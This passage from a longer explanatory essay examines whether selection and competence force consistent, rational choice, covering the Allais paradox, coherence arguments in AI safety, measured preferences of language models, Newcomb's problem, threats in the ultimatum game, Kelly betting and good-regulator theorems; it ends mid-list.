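Fan and colleagues also use the geometric mean to explain the Allais paradox, a famous violation of independence. Most people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $2,400 to also prefer the 34% chance of $2,400.

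In this account, people give each decision a weight that reflects its importance, and become more cautious as the weight rises. For someone with the equivalent of $14,000, the weight would have to be above 0.843 in the first choice and below it in the second. If the weight stayed the same, she would be maximising the expected value of a logarithm, and would satisfy independence. Only the change in weight explains why she violates it, and unless someone can measure the weight separately, such a change could explain almost any pair of choices.

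### The ferry that all the maximisers board

*Darwinian Adverse Selection* (Kuhle 2015) describes a more extreme case in which maximisers die out. Passengers choose between a sound ferry and a leaky one, and every rational passenger takes the sound one. If the sound ferry ever sinks, all the rational passengers drown, while some of the irrational ones are on the other boat.

In his model, the better option is right with probability P in each round, and otherwise the other option is right. Everyone who chooses the wrong option dies. If P is 0.9, the probability that the maximisers survive 50 rounds is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A type that takes the better option only half the time loses half its members in every round, but never all of them.

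The proof is correct, but it assumes infinitely many passengers and no births. With a thousand half-and-half passengers, about one would be left after ten rounds. After twenty rounds, there would be about a 0.1% chance that any were left, while the maximisers would have a 12% chance of all being alive. In a finite population that only shrinks, the irrational types die out too, and in the long run they are less likely than the maximisers to have any survivors.

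Births make Kuhle's conclusion more realistic. Suppose each survivor is replaced by two passengers of the same type. The maximisers double in number each round until an unlucky round kills them all. The half-and-half type stays the same size, and a type that takes the better option 90% of the time grows by about 45% per round in the long run. The winning type is therefore one in which nearly all passengers make the individually best choice and a few take the other boat. As with the seeds, a passenger who cared about the survival of her type would want it to split up.

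### Does competence force consistency?

In these cases, we could find a consistent goal once we knew what selection was counting. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued more generally that any sufficiently capable system will look consistent to us. One argument in his essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* doesn't need a trader. Suppose a hospital spends £1 million on an operation that saves one patient, but refuses to spend £500,000 on equipment that would save five. By moving the money, it could save more people and have money left over. The only way to rule out such improvements is to spend as if every life had the same price.

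The same reasoning works for a cactus. If another gram of spines would yield two more seeds and another gram of roots five, a plant that moved a gram from spines to roots would gain three seeds. Selection tends to favour such plants, so we should expect cacti to come close to a consistent exchange rate between spines and roots, at least in conditions their ancestors often met. Yudkowsky likewise expects that strong pressure for results will remove any inconsistency that makes a system's results worse.

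Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that consistency by itself rules out no behaviour, because any behaviour is optimal for some goal. A robot that twitches forever is consistent if we say that it prefers histories of the world in which it twitches in exactly that way. We can criticise the hospital only because we already know that it is supposed to save lives.

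Yudkowsky's argument still holds despite this objection if we assume the system is useful for something that takes resources, such as curing patients or making money. People rarely build systems to do nothing useful. But then the conclusion about the system's goals depends on this assumption, and the system need only be consistent about what affects its results.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Writers on AI often cite theorems as proof that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will end up with less than it could have had for certain. Thornley points out that the theorems don't prove this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, starts from the axioms and contains nothing about losses. Showing that violating an axiom leads to such losses takes a separate argument, and he thinks the argument for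 the completeness axiom fails.

Suppose an agent has a violin and £10, and can't rank a boat against the violin, with or without the £10. It may swap the violin and the money for the boat, and then swap the boat for the violin alone, which leaves it £10 worse off. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this loss, without ranking the boat against the violin, if it never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the violin and £10, it refuses to swap the boat for the violin alone.

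One reply is that the agent now behaves as if it preferred the boat to the violin, so its preferences have become more complete in practice. A second reply, from Wentworth and Lorell's argument in the previous section, is that such an agent could often do better by agreeing in advance to fill the gaps in its preferences. In 2023, Sami Petersen defended Thornley's position by formalizing the rule and proving that agents who follow it avoid certain losses. The rule may make the agent's preferences look more complete in some choices, but the agent doesn't need a full ranking from the start.

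Thornley's rule requires a memory, which may be its most important feature for mindless systems. A thermostat can't refuse an option because it turned down a better one last week. The yeast population couldn't avoid types that were worse than its ancestors, since it kept no record of them. Such systems avoid this kind of loss only if their circumstances don't present a series of options that would lead to it, or if the options already fit a single ranking.

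### The preferences of language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether large language models have consistent preferences. They asked a model which of two outcomes it preferred, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a number of lives. They repeated each question with the options reversed, then looked for a set of utilities that, with some random noise, would predict the answers.

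In more capable models, the utilities predicted the answers better and circular preferences became rarer, falling below 1% of the sets of three outcomes in the largest models. These models also tended to value a lottery at close to the average value of its prizes. Some of the preferences were disturbing. The utilities calculated from GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it would not normally say that some nationalities matter more than others.

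Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticised the method later that year in *Randomness, Not Representation*. Mazeika and colleagues had made the model pick one of two options. When Khan and colleagues also let it answer that neither was better, it often did, and the large differences between nationalities mostly disappeared. More generally, they found that small changes in the form of a question could change a model's apparent values.

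Forced choice matters for consistency as well as for the exchange rates. A model that has to pick one option will seem to have complete preferences, even if it has no view. Slight associations in its training data might tip its answers the same way each time, and enough of these answers could fit a smooth scale of utilities. However, the pattern is repeatable under this one way of asking. A blogger who writes as Arctotherium repeated the forced-choice test on newer models in October 2025 and again found very unequal exchange rates in most of them, though Grok 4 Fast treated the groups almost equally.

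The models also had nothing to lose by answering inconsistently. In 2024, Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues had used a slightly stricter test, a game in which the option with the most points came with a "pain" penalty that existed only in the instructions. Some models chose the most points when the described pain was mild and gave up points when it was severe. But the points were imaginary too, so the models had nothing to lose in this test either. If larger models are more consistent in such surveys, it may be because they are better at imitating the consistent people and characters in their training data, and it is unlikely to be because of losses from money pumps.

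## Correlation and commitment: where selected strategies depart from rational choice

A money pump works only against someone whose choices are inconsistent. Rational choice theory also has two rules for people whose preferences are consistent. The first is never to choose an option if another would turn out better whatever else happens. The second is never to rely on a threat or promise that you would have no reason to carry out when the time came. Natural selection can produce organisms that break both rules and still outcompete organisms that follow them.

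### Microbes that feed their neighbours

Suppose microbes live in pairs, and each can release an enzyme that helps its neighbour digest food. Releasing it costs a microbe 1 unit of fitness and gives the neighbour 3. Cooperators release the enzyme and defectors don't, so a microbe's fitness changes as follows:

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +2 | −1 |
| Defect | +3 | 0 |

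This is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the neighbour does, so cooperating is strictly dominated, even though two cooperators do better than two defectors.

If the microbes pair up at random, cooperators and defectors have the same mix of neighbours. Defectors then always leave more offspring, and under the replicator rule the cooperators die out. But a microbe's offspring often settle beside it, so neighbours tend to be relatives. Biologists call this tendency of like to meet like assortment. Suppose that with probability r a microbe's neighbour is a relative of the same type, and that otherwise the neighbour is a random member of the population. If p is the share of cooperators, the average changes in fitness are

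cooperator: 3 × [r + (1 − r)p] − 1

defector: 3 × (1 − r)p

difference: 3r − 1

Cooperators therefore spread whenever r is more than 1/3, however rare they are. For example, if r is 1/2 and only 10% of the microbes cooperate, a cooperator has a cooperating neighbour 55% of the time and gains 0.65 on average. A defector has a cooperating neighbour only 5% of the time and gains 0.15 on average.

Each cooperator would still have gained 1 more by defecting next to the same neighbour. Defectors do worse because their neighbours are more often defectors. The proof that strictly dominated types die out does not require the types to have minds, but it assumes that every type meets the same mix of others. That assumption fails when relatives live together.

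### Averaging with conditional probabilities

The philosopher Brian Skyrms noticed that this calculation has the same form as a theory of rational choice. Skyrms (1994), in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, argues that the right framework for evolution with assortment is the one that Richard Jeffrey developed for human decisions in his book *The Logic of Decision*. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent works out the value of an act by weighting each possible result by its probability given that act:

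value of act = sum of P(state given act) × utility of act in that state

If we replace the act with a type of microbe, the state with the type of its neighbour, and utility with fitness, we get the averages above. Philosophers call Jeffrey's approach evidential decision theory, because it treats an act as evidence about the world. In causal decision theory, if an act can't influence a state, the state's probability stays the same whichever act the agent is considering. If a causal theorist thinks the neighbour will cooperate with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q − 1 and defecting is worth 3q, so she defects whatever q is.

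The match with Jeffrey's theory doesn't show that his theory gives good advice. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) works through a standard objection to it. In its example, smoking is harmless and adds 5 units of utility, but a certain gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. Cancer reduces utility by 100 units. Three-quarters of smokers have the gene, compared with a tenth of non-smokers, and the risk of cancer is 80% with the gene and 20% without it. Smokers therefore have a 65% risk of cancer and an average utility of −60, while non-smokers have a 26% risk and an average of −26. An evidential theorist who goes by these figures gives up smoking, although quitting can't change whether she has the gene.

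The same figures would determine which type spread. If children inherited the taste and the gene together, smokers would become rarer even though smoking only benefited them. Similarly, a harmless gene can become rare because it sits close to a harmful one on the same chromosome. Selection responds to any correlation between a type and its success, whether or not the type's behaviour causes that success.

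### Newcomb's problem

In 1969 Robert Nozick published a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb to which the two theories give different answers. A clear box contains $1,000, and you can take either an opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that one. Otherwise it left the box empty.

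An evidential theorist takes only the opaque box, because people who do so get 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, while people who take both boxes get 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. A causal theorist takes both, because her choice can't change what is in the opaque box, and taking both always gets her $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes this as a conflict between avoiding dominated options and maximising expected utility, and argues that both theories misrepresent the causal structure of the problem.

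Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a third approach, functional decision theory. An agent that follows it treats its decision as the output of a procedure, and asks what would follow if that procedure gave one answer or another. Since the predictor studied the same procedure, the agent takes one box. It keeps smoking, because a person's genes don't depend on how she makes decisions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the related idea that an agent should treat its exact copies as completely under its "logical control". Two copies playing a prisoner's dilemma against each other would then both cooperate.

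### Do one-boxers take over?

Topper tried to settle the dispute by simulating evolution. In the first simulation, 10,000 agents played prisoner's dilemmas in random pairs. Two cooperators got 7 each, two defectors got 4 each, and when a defector met a cooperator, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. A third of the agents always cooperated. Another third always defected, as causal decision theory recommends. The rest were functional agents. Before each game, every agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. The functional agents cooperated only if the signal showed another functional agent.

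In the first generation, the functional agents averaged 6.8 per game, the defectors 6.1 and the cooperators 3.1. Agents with higher scores were more likely to reproduce, and the functional agents eventually took over. They did so even when causal agents began with about 90% of the population, as long as mutation kept changing some agents' types. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, the functional agents also defected and did no better than the causal ones.

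Topper also simulated a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are clear. The predictor fills the large box if it predicts that the agent would leave the small one behind even after seeing both full. With $10,000 and $1,000 in the boxes and a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $9,910 and two-boxers $1,100, so the functional agents took over within 100 generations. In six further runs with random rewards and predictor accuracy, the functional agents quickly took over in three.

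These results don't depend on anything the functional agents think. A microbe that could smell its neighbour's type and released the enzyme only to its own type would have the same advantage in the prisoner's dilemma. The signal gives the functional agents cooperative partners, much as living beside relatives does for the microbes. Topper hoped the simulations would dissolve some of the philosophical questions about rationality, but causal theorists never denied that one-boxers get richer. They think the predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose badly.

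### Is the gene the one that chooses?

A causal theorist can also reply that cooperating microbes don't break the rule against dominated options, because we have picked the wrong chooser. If the gene for cooperation is the agent, its "choice" affects every microbe that carries it, including many of the neighbours. Suppose the gene is rare and switches all its carriers from defecting to cooperating. Each carrier loses 1 and, with probability r, gains 3 from a neighbouring carrier. The average net gain per carrier is 3r − 1, all of it caused by the gene. Causal decision theory then recommends cooperation exactly when cooperation spreads.

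This reply works well when neighbours are relatives. A mutant that stops releasing the enzyme may at first get a payoff of 3 from a cooperating neighbour, but its descendants settle beside one another and get nothing.

Treating genes as if they were rational strategists works less well for the microbes in Peter Godfrey-Smith's reply to Dennett, where carriers of gene A and carriers of gene B live side by side and help each other. Both genes can spread, although gene A would do better if its carriers stopped helping, since B's carriers would go on helping them.

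The causal calculation is still useful for predicting what would happen if a new mutant appeared. A version of gene A that kept its carriers beside B but made them stop helping would replace the original. Topper's functional agents could be invaded in the same way. Among themselves they average 6.7 per game, but a rare defector that gave off the same signals would average 9.4. Topper's simulations included no such defector. Conditional probabilities show which of the existing types will spread, but whether cooperation lasts depends on whether a mutant can keep cooperative partners without cooperating itself.

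The causal theorist can give a similar reply to Newcomb's problem. If an engineer builds a robot before the predictor examines it, her design causes the prediction, so she should build a robot that takes one box. Both theories therefore agree about which robot to build, and disagree only about what it would be rational for the robot to choose once the boxes are in front of it.

### Programs that learn to take both boxes

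Some learning programs end up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even though they would earn more by taking one. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied programs that estimate the reward from each action, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes try another. The environments responded to each program's policy as well as its actions.

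Their version of Newcomb's problem pays 10 for a full opaque box and 5 for the clear one. If the program takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. The average rewards are

one box: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5

overall: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

Always taking one box is the best policy and earns 10 per round. But whatever its current policy, the program estimates that taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so it takes both more often. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty more often, which lowers the program's estimates for both choices. If the policy settles, it settles on taking both boxes, which earns 5 per round.

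Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program keeps trying every action and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, one in which every action it takes is the best available given that policy. According to *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey introduced ratifiability to deal with cases like Newcomb's problem, which had convinced him that his original theory was sometimes wrong about which act to choose. The program therefore ends up making the same choice as a causal theorist, even though it doesn't represent causes.

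Bell and colleagues use self-driving cars to illustrate the practical problem. Suppose a company chooses at random each day whether its cars will drive cautiously or aggressively. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they treat the cars the same either way. The company finds that the cautious days have fewer accidents and makes all its cars cautious. Other drivers then learn that these cars always give way, and start cutting in front of them. The experiment couldn't reveal this because it tested cautious acts, not a cautious policy that other drivers knew about.

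The result also depends on what the predictor can foresee. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows how often the program takes one box, but not what it will do on a particular round. If the predictor could foresee each choice with the same accuracy, including the experimental ones, the program would find a full box more often when it took one box, and would learn to take just one. A program that stops experimenting early might keep taking one box because it never learned what taking both would earn. Bell and colleagues looked only at programs that estimate the value of actions, and left other common kinds of learning for later work.

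Earlier studies they cite examined learners that score whole policies instead. These learners usually settle on the policy with the highest average reward, which here means taking one box. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) goes further, with environments that can train a copy of the program to test how it would behave in other circumstances. One-boxing is the best strategy in this framework too.

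Sometimes a person or another program oversees a program by scoring its actions. Oesterheld (2019) shows that if the overseer rewards each action by its expected utility, the program's behavior can depend on both the decision theory it uses to choose actions and the one the overseer uses to evaluate them. Changing the program's own theory may therefore make no difference to what it does.

### Threats that are rarely tested

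The rule against empty threats comes from games in which one player moves after another. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to share some money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide it as proposed, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. She might threaten to refuse any offer below half. But once she has a low offer, refusing it only costs her money, so a proposer who thinks she cares only about money will ignore the threat.

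Game theorists call a set of strategies "subgame perfect" if each player's strategy is the best reply from every point that the game could reach. In the ultimatum game, the proposer then offers as little as possible and the responder accepts. Many other pairs of strategies are Nash equilibria. For example, if a responder will refuse anything under £9 and a proposer offers £9, neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

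People don't usually play the subgame-perfect strategies. In the first experiment, which Werner Güth and colleagues published in 1982, the most common offer was half. In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) asked whether an evolving population would play them. They explain their results with a simplified game that has only two possible offers. If the players are dividing £4, a fair proposer offers £2, which everyone accepts, and a greedy proposer offers £1, which some responders accept and others refuse.

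If y is the share of responders who refuse £1, greedy proposers average 3(1 − y) pounds and fair ones get £2, so fair proposers do better when y is more than 1/3. If x is the share of greedy proposers, refusers average x pounds less per game than accepters, because they lose £1 whenever they meet a greedy proposer. Selection against refusing therefore weakens toward zero as greedy proposers disappear.

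Suppose that 60% of responders refuse low offers and 20% of proposers make them. Under the continuous version of the replicator rule, the proposers who make low offers die out while about 52% of responders would still refuse them. These responders survive because they no longer receive low offers. But if half of the proposers make low offers at first and half of the responders refuse them, the share of refusers falls below a third before the low offers disappear. Low offers then become profitable again, and eventually every proposer makes them and every responder accepts.

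Refusing is a "weakly dominated" strategy, meaning it never does better than accepting and sometimes does worse. Unlike the cooperating microbes, which needed relatives as neighbours to survive, the refusers can survive even if everyone meets at random, because refusing does no worse than accepting once the population has settled.

### What if mistakes keep testing the threat?

Perhaps refusers survive only because the model lets greedy proposers die out completely. In a real population, mistakes or mutations would produce some low offers for ever. Gale and colleagues therefore simulated a game with 40 units to share, in which a fixed fraction of each group misread the situation and copied strategies suited to other games. They started with every strategy equally common. When 1% of proposers misread the game, the usual offer settled as follows:

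| Responders who misread | Usual offer, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 3 |
| 0.01% | 1 |

Low offers create some pressure against refusing, but responders' misreadings keep producing new refusers. The subgame-perfect offer of 1 appears only if responders make far fewer mistakes than proposers.

Gale and colleagues expect the opposite, because a responder has little to lose by refusing a low offer and so has less reason to pay attention. When they reran the simulation with mistakes that became more common as the amount at stake fell, the offer settled at 9 in all sixteen versions. They warn against taking the figure of roughly 20% too seriously, because it changes with the kinds of mistake people make. They also expect random shocks to move the population to the subgame-perfect outcome over a very long time.

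*Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* cautions against using the two-offer game to explain the full game without showing how the two are connected. It finds a separate small game inside the full game for each equilibrium that isn't subgame perfect, and shows that the same kind of dynamics applies in each case.

### Anger and honesty as commitments

Real responders often feel angry about low offers. The economist Robert Frank argued in his 1988 book *Passions within Reason* that such feelings evolved because they make threats and promises believable. If other people can see that a woman will take revenge however much it harms her, they are less likely to cheat her. They will also trust her with money if they can see that guilt would stop her from cheating. In both cases she gains from a disposition that sometimes makes her act against her interests.

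This explanation works only if the disposition is visible and hard to fake. Frank pointed to signs that people can't easily control, such as blushing. He didn't expect honest people to replace cheats completely, because checking for these signs takes effort. If nearly everyone were honest, few people would bother to check, and cheats would do well again.

The signs needn't be very reliable if the stakes are high enough. Topper discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a driver finds someone stranded in a desert. The driver will take her to town if he believes that she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. She values her life at $1 million and has no money with her. If the driver judges people correctly 70% of the time, the average results are

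someone who would pay: 0.7 × (−$1,000) + 0.3 × (−$1,000,000) = −$300,700

someone who wouldn't: 0.7 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.3 × $0 = −$700,000

With these stakes, the traveller does better if she is someone who would pay, as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time. But once she reaches the town, paying gains her nothing and costs her $1,000. If she chooses each act by its effects, she won't pay, and if the driver can tell this, he will leave her in the desert.

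### Can you decide to be someone who pays?

Natural selection can give a person a conscience without her choosing it, but someone who knows that she would benefit from one has to acquire it by other means. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a rational person would choose to become what he called a constrained maximiser, who cooperates with people she expects to cooperate with her. Since others can partly see what she is like, she will get more chances to cooperate than someone who cheats whenever it is advantageous. Gauthier also claimed that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

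Parfit disagreed with this last step. He imagined a robber who threatens to hurt a man's family unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so the robber can see that threats won't work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but this doesn't make what he does under its influence rational.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, raises a further difficulty. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A machine will detect your intention at midnight, and the money will be in your account before it is time to drink. You keep the money even if you don't drink the toxin.

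Tomorrow afternoon, you will have no reason to drink the toxin. If you know this tonight, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink it, however much you want the money. You could sign a contract to give away $2 million if you didn't drink, but then you would have changed the reasons you will have tomorrow instead of forming an intention in spite of them.

Gauthier later answered that a plan can give you a reason to carry it out if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made the plan. He therefore thought you should drink the toxin, since a millionaire who has been ill for a day is better off than someone who never got the money. By the same test, the traveller should pay the driver. But the test doesn't support carrying out a threat that has failed, because a responder who refuses £1 ends up with less than if she had never planned to refuse. So even if Gauthier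 is right about promises, the surviving refusers in the ultimatum game still act irrationally by his theory.

A mindless system doesn't face this puzzle, because it doesn't reconsider. If the billionaire's machine read robots' programs, a robot programmed to drink would get the money and then drink. Topper thinks functional agents can get the same benefit while still deliberating, because they ask which answer their decision procedure should give, and so would pay the driver without a contract. A causal theorist would say that such an agent gains from the ride but makes an expensive mistake by paying at the end.

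### Scoring acts and scoring policies

Both rules make sense for an agent that decides each act as it comes up. By the time it acts, the microbe already has its neighbour, the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, and the proposer has made the low offer. But a strategy can affect all three beforehand, either because relatives share it or because others can tell what it is. The best strategy may therefore include acts that look like mistakes at the time.

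If everyone meets at random and nobody can tell who follows which strategy, a strictly dominated strategy still dies out, whether or not its followers have minds. The population of refusers is also a Nash equilibrium, since no responder could earn more by switching to another rule.

A process without a mind can be bound by either kind of limit, depending on what it scores. Selection between inherited strategies scores whole strategies, while Bell and colleagues' programs score individual acts. Bell and colleagues suggest that a program could avoid taking both boxes if it learned to predict the reward from each policy, but they don't know how practical this would be. A program with two possible actions in each of twenty situations has only 40 actions to score but more than a million policies, even without counting those that choose at random.

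## Limits set by information

A policy can't respond to something it can't detect, and a search through every possible policy wouldn't find an exception. If a desert seed receives the same signals before wet and dry years, any rule it follows gives it the same chance of sprouting in both. A person guessing the weather from a windowless room has the same problem. This limit doesn't depend on beliefs or preferences, so it applies to anything that has inputs and outputs. We only have to decide what counts as success, such as money for a gambler or descendants for a plant.

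### What is a tip worth?

The Kelly betting rule comes from a puzzle about inside information. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire while he can still bet on them. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money. If the wire is always accurate, he should stake all his money each time, doubling it with every bet.

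Suppose instead that the wire is right 90% of the time. Staking everything would now ruin him sooner or later. If he stakes a fraction f of his money, each correct tip multiplies it by 1 + f and each wrong one by 1 − f. It grows fastest in the long run when f is 0.8:

average log growth = 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 ≈ 0.53

Logarithms here and below are to base 2, so a log growth of 1 would mean that his money doubled with every bet. A log growth of 0.53 means that it grows by a factor of about 1.44 with each bet.

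This is also the amount of information in the tip. The entropy of an uncertain event is the average of log(1 ÷ p), where p is the probability of whatever happens, and its unit is the bit. A game between equal teams has an entropy of 1 bit. After a tip, the remaining entropy is

0.9 × log(1 ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × log(1 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.47

The tip therefore removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty, which is the "mutual information" between the tip and the result. Kelly proved that at fair odds the gambler's best growth rate always equals the mutual information.

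The logarithm appears because the gambler's winnings multiply from one bet to the next, and it does not depend on how much he enjoys money. If he could bet only one dollar a week and never reinvest his winnings, he should stake the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. Plant lineages also grow by multiplication, so the gambler's calculation applies to them too.

### The limit for a lineage

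Suppose that wet and dry years are equally likely, and that every seed must develop into either a wet-year or a dry-year plant. A plant that matches the year leaves 4 seeds, and one that doesn't leaves none. Without any warning, the lineage grows fastest in the long run if its seeds split evenly between the two types, and it then doubles every year. If the soil gives a sign that is right in 90% of years, the best split is for 90% of the seeds to develop into the type that matches the sign. The lineage then grows by a factor of 3.6 when the sign is right and 0.4 when it is wrong, which works out to about 2.89 a year in the long run, or 1.44 times the yearly factor without the sign.

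Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010), in *The fitness value of information*, prove the general result. Let x be the share of seeds that develop to suit the year that actually comes, and d the number of seeds that a matching plant leaves in such a year. Then

average log growth = average of log d + average of log x

The lineage's rule affects only the second term. This term is highest when, after each sign, the shares equal the probabilities of the kinds of year given that sign. (For any other shares x and true probabilities p, the average of log(x ÷ p) is negative, because the natural logarithm of a number is never more than the number minus 1.) The second term then equals minus the entropy that remains after the sign. Without a sign, its highest value is minus the full entropy of the weather. The most that the sign can add is the difference:

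gain in log growth = entropy before the sign − entropy after it = mutual information

The value of d cancels out, so the gain is the same whether a matching plant leaves 4 seeds or 400.

Mistakes are usually less deadly than this, and then the mutual information is only an upper limit. Take the desert plant described earlier, which does best without a sign when 42% of its seeds sprout. With a sign, the best it can do is:

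| Sign is right | Sprout after "wet" | Sprout after "dry" | Growth rises by a factor of | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 78% | 5% | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 90% of the time | 100% | 0% | 1.36 | 1.44 |
| Always | 100% | 0% | 1.54 | 2 |

The plant reaches the limit only if hedging is its best strategy both without the sign and after every sign. Once all its seeds sprout after a "wet" sign, it has no more seeds to commit to rain, so it can't make full use of a better sign. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) finds a similar pattern in another model, where each extra bit of information raises growth by less than the one before.

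The proof also assumes that the whole population faces the same weather and sees the same sign. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2005), in an earlier paper with the same title, distinguish these shared risks from separate ones, such as the risk that a predator catches a particular animal.

### Requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby found a related limit on control, which he called the law of requisite variety and explained in a 1956 book. Suppose a greenhouse faces eight kinds of weather and has a vent with two positions. With the vent in either position, each kind of weather produces a different temperature. However someone sets the vent, one position must serve for at least four kinds of weather, so the greenhouse will have at least four different temperatures.

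We can also state the law in bits. Once we know the vent's position, the weather tells us the temperature and the temperature tells us the weather, so the two are equally uncertain. Learning the vent's position can't make the temperature less predictable on average. Therefore

entropy of temperature ≥ entropy of weather − information the vent's position carries about the weather

If the eight kinds of weather are equally likely, their entropy is 3 bits, and a vent with two positions can remove at most 1 bit. A vent with eight positions would do no better if its sensor could only distinguish sun from cloud.

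The law depends on different weather leading to different temperatures. With thick walls, several kinds of weather would produce the same temperature inside, so the greenhouse would need fewer vent positions. The law also limits only how steady the temperature can be, and a steady temperature can still be too low.

### Must a good controller contain a model?

Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant later made a stronger claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They concluded that the brain, if it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its surroundings. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state of the system in the same way.

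Suppose that in windy weather the greenhouse's controller sometimes opens the vent, which gives 18°C, and sometimes shuts it, which gives 20°C. If 20°C is at least as common as 18°C overall, always shutting the vent in wind would make their frequencies more unequal, which lowers the entropy of the temperature. If 18°C is more common, always opening the vent in wind would do the same. An optimal controller therefore always produces the same temperature in the same weather. It might still switch between two vent positions that give the same temperature, but using only one would be simpler.

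This proves much less than the title states. Conant and Ashby allow that needlessly complicated regulators can be optimal without being models. Their definition of a model is also very weak, since it requires only that the weather determine the vent's position. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that a regulator that does the same thing in every state would count as a model. If the temperature is steadiest with the vent shut, a vent rusted shut would count as a model of the weather. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects on similar grounds to using this theorem as proof that an agent needs an internal model.

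An outcome can have low entropy and still be bad. A reader gives an example in the comments on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post by John Wentworth. If a street cleaner's efforts only sometimes work, the street is most predictable when he does nothing, because it is then always full of rubbish. Wentworth replies that one can construct an outcome whose entropy falls exactly when expected utility rises, but he agrees that the original proof doesn't cover this construction.

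### Wentworth's repair

In the post itself, from 2021, Wentworth asks when a regulator would have to store something that deserves to be called a model. He gives four conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- It receives information in two stages, and must store what it needs from the first stage until it decides.
- It stores as little as possible.
- The second stage can set it many different tasks, enough that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different actions in at least one of them.

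Suppose a program reads some weather records in the morning and then loses access to them. In the evening, someone offers it a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow, at a price it couldn't have predicted. If one set of records makes rain 60% likely and another makes it 70% likely, the program has to distinguish them, because at 65p it should buy only in the second case. If two sets of records give the same probability, it doesn't need to distinguish them. So a program that makes the best decision at every price while storing as little as possible must store the probability of rain, in some encoding, and nothing else.

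This is a real model, but the repaired theorem has demanding conditions. It doesn't apply to a simple thermostat, which stores nothing and has only one task. An animal's memory uses energy, which creates selection pressure to keep it small, but that pressure won't necessarily make it as small as possible.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, instead prove a weaker claim about every successful regulator, that an observer can always interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. For example, suppose a thermostat is meant to keep a room between 19°C and 25°C. The room warms by 1°C a minute with the heater on and cools by 1°C a minute with it off, and the thermostat runs the heater whenever the last reading was below 22°C.

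An observer can interpret "heater on" as the belief that the room is from 19°C up to 22°C, and "heater off" as the belief that it is between 22°C and 25°C. If the heater is on and the belief is true, the room will be between 20°C and 23°C a minute later. A reading below 22°C then leaves the heater on, and any other reading turns it off. In both cases, the new belief is also true.

On this view, the rusted vent also has a belief, but a trivial one, that the weather is whatever it can cope with. Virgo and colleagues accept this and hold that the observer supplies both the goal and the interpretation, as in Dennett's intentional stance. Their theorem therefore doesn't measure how much a regulator has learned about its surroundings.

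### What capable agents must encode

In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that can keep doing well when its surroundings change in enough different ways must have learned an approximate causal model. For example, an agent might rely on a barometer's needle, which falls when the air pressure does. To keep doing well if someone glues the needle in place, the agent has to know that the pressure moves the needle and not the other way round.

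The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, concerns an agent whose surroundings stay the same while its goals change. They assume that:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes.
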